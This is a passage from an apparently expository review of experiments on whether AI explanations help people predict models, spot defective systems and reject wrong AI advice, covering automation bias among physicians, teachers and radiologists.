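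In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, some of them in a comparison group without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then guessed the model's price for twelve new ones. Those who saw the two-fact model with its weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, guessed most accurately. Those who saw the eight-fact model with its weights did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. Showing the weights therefore helped people predict the model only when it was simple enough to work out in their heads.

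### Predicting language models from their stated reasons

A language model has far too many internal weights for anyone to inspect in this way, so its written reasons are often all an overseer has. Hong and Roth tested whether such reasons help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model) and an altered version of the question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the altered version. In a second phase, people also saw the model's reasons for its first answer.

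Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, but most people would call the gain in confidence large.

The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", people predicted the model's answer correctly 82% of the time without explanations and 84% with them. When they reversed an assumption behind the question, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss. The explanations often did not mention the condition that had changed, so they did not help people predict the new answer. Sometimes they misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant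 wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. A tester could therefore make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different questions.

How much explanations help with prediction also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predicting a model's news summaries but needed much improvement for its medical suggestions, where a mistaken prediction would matter more.

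Newer studies often replace the human predictor with another language model, which is much cheaper. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models tried to predict the behaviour of two others. The original explanations did not improve their predictions. Explanations produced after extra training helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer that were often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that the most useful feature-based explanations pointed to the most influential sentence in the source text, and that rewriting explanations more fluently did not necessarily help.

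These results may not carry over to human overseers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model used as the predictor agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. There is little direct evidence about people, and it concerns a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Recognising a defective system

A committee has to notice when a system is unfit for use, as well as predict individual outputs. Some defects don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. For example, a model that reads X-rays may have learned to rely on a tag showing which hospital took the image. It will do well in tests at that hospital and fail elsewhere.

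In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected models that gave wrong answers, but mainly because they could see that the breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a model that had learned to rely on the picture's background. Most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

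In a later, larger study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge sound models and models with a hidden shortcut, and told half of them that there might be a shortcut (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
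|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the defective model 3 instead of 4, so the explanations made them more hesitant. But those who saw training examples also rated the sound model 3. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted with no visible gain in sensitivity. The only group that rejected the defective model had both a warning and a tool that measured how much the model relied on particular concepts. Someone has to name the suspicious concept before using that tool, and a committee can do that only if it already suspects the shortcut.

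Some explanations may well reveal shortcuts nobody suspected, as *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, but people may still not reject the model. Many of the dog-breed testers did not, even though their heatmaps pointed to the background.

Only about half of these participants had ever trained a model, so professionals might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income, along with displays from one of two widely used tools, either SHAP or one that showed the workings of a simpler type of model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about the spike. One participant who saw it admitted not knowing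 the reason for it, but decided that it made sense because the display showed it so clearly.

On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw displays with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real displays, but they were no less likely to consider it ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready. Around half could not explain what the scores in the displays meant, and for each type of display, no more than 6% could explain them accurately. More experienced participants read the displays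 better and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking overseers whether they understand a system is much easier than testing them, but people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things. Psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts how people feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail.

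*Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading its explanations, but predicted its decisions poorly. According to the review *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people in such a study consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. Extra explanations may make the problem worse. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that they may simply make a system seem more trustworthy.

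People can also underestimate their understanding. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which people who saw a model's inner workings did better on tests of understanding but rated their own understanding lower. This may be because they had discovered how much there was to know. An organisation that chose its overseers by their self-ratings might turn down the better-informed candidates.

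Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly compared how people felt with how they performed. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines, using highlights that supposedly marked the part the AI had relied on. The researchers shifted the highlights to overlap the part the AI had actually used either fully or partly.

| Overlap with the true part | Correct predictions | People who said they understood the AI |
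|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

At the two lower levels, people predicted little better than chance, but well over a third of them still believed they understood. People's ratings of their own understanding were moderately related to their accuracy when the highlights were fully correct and mostly unrelated otherwise. An overseer usually cannot tell whether the highlights are fully correct.

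Self-ratings are sometimes informative, but they are too unreliable to replace a test. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, participants who felt more confident about the displays tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But when Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, they found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

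### From prediction to oversight

A good score on a simulation test is better evidence than a feeling of understanding, but it does not show that someone can catch errors. The overseer of a single output can already see what the system has decided, and needs to know whether the decision is wrong. An officer who had memorised the bank's formula could predict every decision without knowing which applicants would repay their loans, so the officer's d′ could be zero.

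In their experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced this apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The weights showed why the price was too high, but people seem to have been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout.

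In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, which used only the easily predicted two-fact model. There it disappeared again for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual layout. These experiments show that a display can improve prediction and make error-catching worse. Because they compare displays, they don't show that the best individual predictors were the worst at catching errors. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found a similar gap when people picked the more accurate of two models. Using fewer facts, which had made the apartment model easier to predict, made no detectable difference to their choices.

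Good predictors may also have the wrong idea of how the system works. With fully correct highlights, 23 of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, but only 12 of them could name the pattern the AI used. Nine named a wrong pattern, and two reported none. Some may have just struggled to put it into words. But suppose a loan officer believes the bank's model uses income when it really uses postcode. If richer people mostly live in certain areas, the officer will predict most decisions correctly, but will expect the model to approve a well-paid applicant from a poor district when it will refuse. That is the refusal the officer most needs to question, and a test using typical applicants would probably not include it.

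Conversely, people can catch errors without being able to predict what the system will do. The dog-breed testers rejected bad models because they knew the dogs' breeds. This works only if the overseer can judge the case independently. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might behave differently on tasks they have no prior knowledge of.

Prediction matters more when the system changes. Suppose a radiologist has learned that the head-scan tool nearly always wrongly flags thickened membrane, and after an update it stops. The outputs for these scans are now correct, so someone who checks only for errors will see nothing unusual. The radiologist, who expected a flag, will notice that the tool is behaving differently and can ask the committee to find out what else has changed.

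## Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Even if explanations do little to improve prediction, they could help overseers with their main job of rejecting wrong outputs. Developers often hope that an overseer who sees the reasons for an output will notice when those reasons don't make sense.

The usual experiment divides people into three groups that judge the same cases. The first group works alone, the second sees an AI system's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the second and third groups, since the first group doesn't see the advice either.

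Researchers split the results by whether the AI's advice was right, because people's overall accuracy can rise even when they catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If people accept 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, their accuracy is 76%. If an explanation makes them accept 5 percentage points more of both, their accuracy rises to 79%, but the share of wrong answers they reject falls from 40% to 35%.

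Most papers call accepting wrong advice "overreliance" and rejecting correct advice "underreliance". Underreliance is the false-alarm rate, and overreliance is 100% minus the hit rate, so a hit rate of 40% means overreliance of 60%.

### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that explanations had raised accuracy in earlier studies only when the AI was much better at the task than the participants, who could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often. To avoid this, they chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some of their 1,626 online participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time.

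Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. The explanations were highlighted phrases in the reviews, or a short written argument for the law-school questions. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with advice and 88% with advice and highlights. People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy.

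In Bansal and colleagues' experiments with beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. The researchers also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its doubtful advice, but they were no more accurate overall. People liked this kind of explanation more when a person had written it, but it was no more effective.

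Written reasons from a language model can have the same effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 cases with each of five displays, four of which included GPT-4's answer. That answer was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases. The table shows the average of the tutors' and lay people's results, with d′ and the criterion c calculated from those averages. The first row compares the answers people gave alone with the GPT-4 answers they would have seen.

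| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4's answer | 71% | 17% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Answer and highlights | 72% | 15% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Answer and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Answer, highlights and reasons | 78% | 12% | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both wrong and correct answers, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, was about the same in all four displays with AI, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Written reasons raised the criterion, so they mainly made people more reluctant to reject an answer.

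The first row is more worrying because people who had not seen GPT-4's answers were better at disagreeing selectively with its errors than people who had. People who saw an answer seem to have relied on it in place of some of their own judgement. Lay people followed GPT-4 more than the tutors did, and were more accurate as a result (75% against 71%), but they also accepted more of its errors. Neither group matched GPT-4's own accuracy of 80% with any display.

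### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people accept explanations without examining them, a display could make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which of about ten ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right one 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds.

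| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first raised the share of wrong suggestions they rejected from 36% to 52%, but about half of those who rejected a wrong suggestion then picked another wrong ingredient. Even when they had to think first, people did far worse where the AI was wrong than people who never saw its advice.

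When people thought first, they caught more of the AI's errors, but their total accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. An organisation might accept that loss where missed errors do serious harm, but overseers might object, since people rated these designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing a display.

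The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because no group saw the suggestions without them. The bad advice alone could have caused the fall from 49% to 8%.

### Making the answer cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people skip checking because it takes too much effort. In their view, a person who receives advice can accept it, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much effort as solving, the explanation saves no effort.

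One study used mazes to test whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs. People had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted a path from the start to that exit. Whenever the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by following the path, without solving the maze.

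In the first experiment, 340 people worked on easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the hard ones.

A second experiment described the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). The description contained all the information needed to find the error, but people had to trace the path through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlighted paths, and about as many as people who got no explanation. This is good evidence that effort affects whether people reject wrong answers, because only the ease of checking had changed.

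In a third experiment, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, which shows that people don't follow an AI once they can see it is wrong. But the group was tiny, and a program that can colour the path blue has already found the error, so it could reject the exit itself.

In a fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The AI's answer was wrong in about a quarter of these mazes, so accepting every answer cost people an average of about 12 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower. At the lower rate, someone who did not enjoy mazes had little reason to check. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong, accepting every answer would cost half a cent per maze at the higher rate, so people may stop checking a good system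 even when each error is costly.

### Recruiters and physicians

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because the right path proves which exit is right, whereas professional decisions rarely come with a proof. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants played recruiters and checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria. Half of the candidates were suitable, and 75% of the AI advice was correct.

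Three of the experiments tested explanations. Two used heatmaps that coloured the words supposedly important to the AI's advice, and the third used bars showing how well the candidate met each criterion. The table gives the share of correct decisions, combining people who saw explanations with those who saw only the advice.

| Explanation tested | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
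| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Bar charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 10 points in every experiment, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed this. Removing the time limit did not help either, so lack of time was not the main problem. The bar charts increased people's confidence in the decisions they made after wrong advice, so an overseer who mistakenly approves an output may sincerely believe that a clear display justified it.

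The participants in all three explanation experiments were students. The 242 human-resources employees took part in a separate experiment without explanations, so the experiments did not test whether explanations would help such employees. They were 68% accurate without advice, 71% with correct advice and 56% with wrong advice. Students had done about equally well on the same task, which suggests that some professional experience gives little protection against wrong advice.

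Explanations appeared to help physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The 222 participants diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of written advice, sometimes accompanied by markings on the X-ray that showed where the problem was. The markings raised accuracy by 5.7% among specialists in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists gained 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

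All the advice in that experiment was correct, however, so a physician who followed every suggestion without looking at the image would have had a perfect score. The markings may have helped the non-radiologists see the problem for themselves, or they may just have made the advice more convincing. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice could show which, and a hospital needs to know before relying on the markings as a safeguard.

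Markings may also draw attention away from the rest of an image. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* raises this possibility, based on earlier research on visual cues. A radiologist who looks carefully at the marked region could miss a second problem elsewhere, even if the AI was right about the first.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

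That average covers overall performance, so explanations could still affect how often people accept wrong outputs. If explanations make people accept more correct and incorrect advice alike, the gains and losses can cancel out, as they roughly did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, one AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews, still below the AI's own, and from 81% to 90% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

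Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which includes today's language models. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

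This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is the most encouraging result in this literature, but it comes from an exploratory comparison between experiments that differed in many other ways. An improvement over unaided people also does not show that anyone caught more of the AI's errors.

### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Together with the maze experiments, this suggests that an explanation helps when using it to check the answer takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

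Checking an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs only if the check also comes out differently for right and wrong answers. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice. For example, an AI might accurately describe a shadow on an X-ray but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A physician who checks the description will find no error and may trust the diagnosis more.

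Several results fit this account well. People took about 7 seconds to judge a tutor's praise without AI, and 10 to 12 seconds when they were given GPT-4's answer and reasons. Reading the reasons took longer than doing the task, so they could hardly have made checking easier. Checking an argument about a law-school question is nearly as hard as answering the question. Of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed for that task, only 2% said they had used the explanations to validate the AI's reasoning. Highlights in a review save little work if the reader still has to check for negative remarks that the AI did not highlight.

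*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the maze experiments. In that study, explanations based on the features of a case reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. In the maze experiments, explanations helped only in the hard mazes.

The difference probably comes from what a person needs to know to check the answer. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, however large the maze. But if an AI says that it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, only someone who understands lending can judge whether the debts justify the refusal. A person without that knowledge would find the decision as hard to check as to make. This would also explain why experts could benefit more than novices from explanations in some tasks and less in others. *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations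 in Clinical Diagnosis*, an August 2026 HospiMedica report on a study of skin disease, likewise says that the benefits and risks vary with expertise.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea, that people find it hard to validate an AI's prediction against their own knowledge when they can't see how the AI reached it. The paper reports that explanations improved task performance, so they can help outside of mazes.

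People can accept a wrong output even when the explanation makes the error easy to check. The meal display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's errors came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Comparing the short list with the photograph could have revealed the error, but most people who saw the list from the start accepted the wrong suggestion. They apparently also needed a reason to check, and the only reward for accuracy was a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

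The bar charts in the recruitment experiments are also hard to fit to this account. They broke a decision into separate criteria, which should have shown people where to look. They may well have failed to help because they showed the AI's verdict on each criterion without pointing to the evidence in the CV, so people still had to search for it, but this is an explanation after the fact. Of these studies, only the maze experiments set out to vary the effort of checking. For the others, a defender of the account can always decide afterwards that checking must have been too hard. A stricter test would measure how long people take to solve each case and to check each explanation, then use those times to predict where explanations will help.

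Even so, the account implies that explanations like the head-scan tool's should help with false flags much more than with missed bleeds. When the tool flags a bleed, the radiologist can look at the marked region and decide whether it shows blood or thickened membrane. But when the tool misses a bleed, it marks nothing, so the radiologist has to check the whole scan, as they would without the tool.

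### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these experiments were lay people or students doing harmless tasks for small payments. Professionals have more knowledge to check advice with and more reason to use it, but they also have more cases waiting. The bonus experiment suggests that people accept less wrong advice when the stakes are higher, but it compared bonuses of one cent and fifty cents, so its results can't safely be extrapolated to decisions about a patient's life. Trials that plant errors in the advice given to physicians and teachers are a better guide to how they behave.

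Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in an overseer's usual work. In the experiments that included wrong advice, between 16% and 35% of the advice was wrong, whereas RAPID ICH was wrong about roughly one in seventy of the scans it left unflagged. Participants often practised with feedback first, so they could learn that the AI made mistakes. An explanation that prompts someone to check when one answer in five is wrong may stop doing so after months of correct answers.

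Many of the systems and explanations were simulated, which let researchers control the errors. In the mazes, wrong advice always came with a visibly broken path, but a real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Among the experiments here, explanations most clearly increased the acceptance of errors in the GPT-4 experiment, which used the model's own reasons. Newer models may give better reasons, but they may also be more convincing when they are wrong.

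## Do trained professionals notice errors planted in AI advice?

Researchers test how well training and experience protect professionals from bad AI advice by planting errors in the advice and measuring how much worse the professionals perform.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors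 into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The trial also scored each participating physician's top choice of diagnosis. The best diagnosis earned full marks and a reasonable alternative earned half, according to the trial registry MedPath.

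| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The trial was small but found a large effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for diagnostic reasoning. These scores average all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases where it was wrong. The difference was probably larger among those who read the advice, since the faulty recommendations couldn't mislead physicians who never opened them.

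For the same reason, the scores do not measure how often physicians caught ChatGPT's errors. A physician who read a wrong recommendation and rejected it could score the same as one who ignored ChatGPT altogether, though only the first showed any ability to catch its errors.

### Automation bias or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. The trial compared good and bad advice, both from ChatGPT. The physicians might have done just as badly if a colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, so the result does not necessarily show automation bias.

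The trial also had no group that worked without advice. The error-free recommendations presumably helped the physicians who received them, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a case without advice does no worse by following a wrong recommendation, but still scores below a colleague who received the right one.

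Hospitals should care which explanation is correct because the remedies differ. If physicians defer to computers in particular, a hospital could try to change how they regard AI. If any confident suggestion misleads them, it would do better to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to show people the same wrong information under different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either "a colleague" or "an AI system". The suggested score was too harsh for some teachers, whose student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient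 for the others, whose student had only one correct answer and deserved a 2. The teachers gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested score of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient, but that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to +0.41 points. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

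This supports much of the objection. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the score were 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting correct answers. The AI label increased the error slightly, and only in one direction, so extra deference to AI explains only a small part of the total error.

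It is unclear how much of that total the suggested score caused, because no group marked the work without a suggested score. Some teachers may have departed from the fair mark for their own reasons. Several wrote in their comments that they take illness, learning difficulties or a child's family circumstances into account.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to a harsh AI but not a lenient one because harshness makes a grader look competent. Their evidence is tentative, since the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a mark, and they rated the AI as less able than the human in both versions.

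The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among the others, the effect was small and not significant. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but they don't support appointing the most tech-savvy member of staff as overseer.

The experiment tested teachers' willingness to override the AI more than their ability to detect its errors, because the list made the error obvious. It also can't show whether a teacher who corrected the 5 would have left a fair score alone, since no teacher was shown one. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), another study registered by the same researchers, will examine whether extra information helps teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

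### Wrong advice in medical imaging

Some medical experiments do include a comparison in which clinicians get no advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were about 73% accurate. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others.

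The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heatmap showed which part of the X-ray the model had used. The biased model lowered their accuracy, according to HealthDay (2023), so bad advice was worse than none. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that the heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise the biased model.

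*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made a similar comparison with false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessel walls), once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

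Experience gave less protection against planted errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

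| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' accuracy was within three points of each other when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that had tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

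A person's score can drop for reasons other than copying the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee radiologists received deliberately wrong estimates for breast images, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This stricter rule excludes unrelated mistakes, though a trainee might have made the same mistake unaided. None of these imaging experiments compared advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human, so they can't show whether a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague would have misled participants as much.

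### Warning cues from other models

If training and experience don't protect professionals from errors in AI advice, a well-timed warning might. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. These physicians had also been trained in AI, for at least ten hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. They again diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

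One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The general cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect errors. The specific cue gave an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each accuracy rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

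These results don't establish that the cues undid half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

The physicians may also not have detected the errors themselves. The three models had already assessed every recommendation, so a physician could score higher by distrusting whatever came with a red light, without getting any better at spotting mistakes. In the maze experiments, a path that turned blue after crossing a wall gave a similar cue. The parallel is not exact, because a red light indicates only that something may be wrong. The physician still has to find the right diagnosis, and the graders marked the reasoning as well as the answer.

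The general cue could have improved judgement in a more lasting way, by teaching physicians to expect a certain number of errors. But the same group received both cues, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Another experiment could separate them by giving some physicians only the general cue, or by occasionally showing the wrong colour. If scores fell sharply whenever a faulty recommendation had a green light, that would show the physicians had been following the light.

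In practice, the light would also sometimes show the wrong colour. Language models can share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same material. When models share an error, the light could turn green and make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Researchers inserted the errors in this trial by hand, and other models may catch those more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

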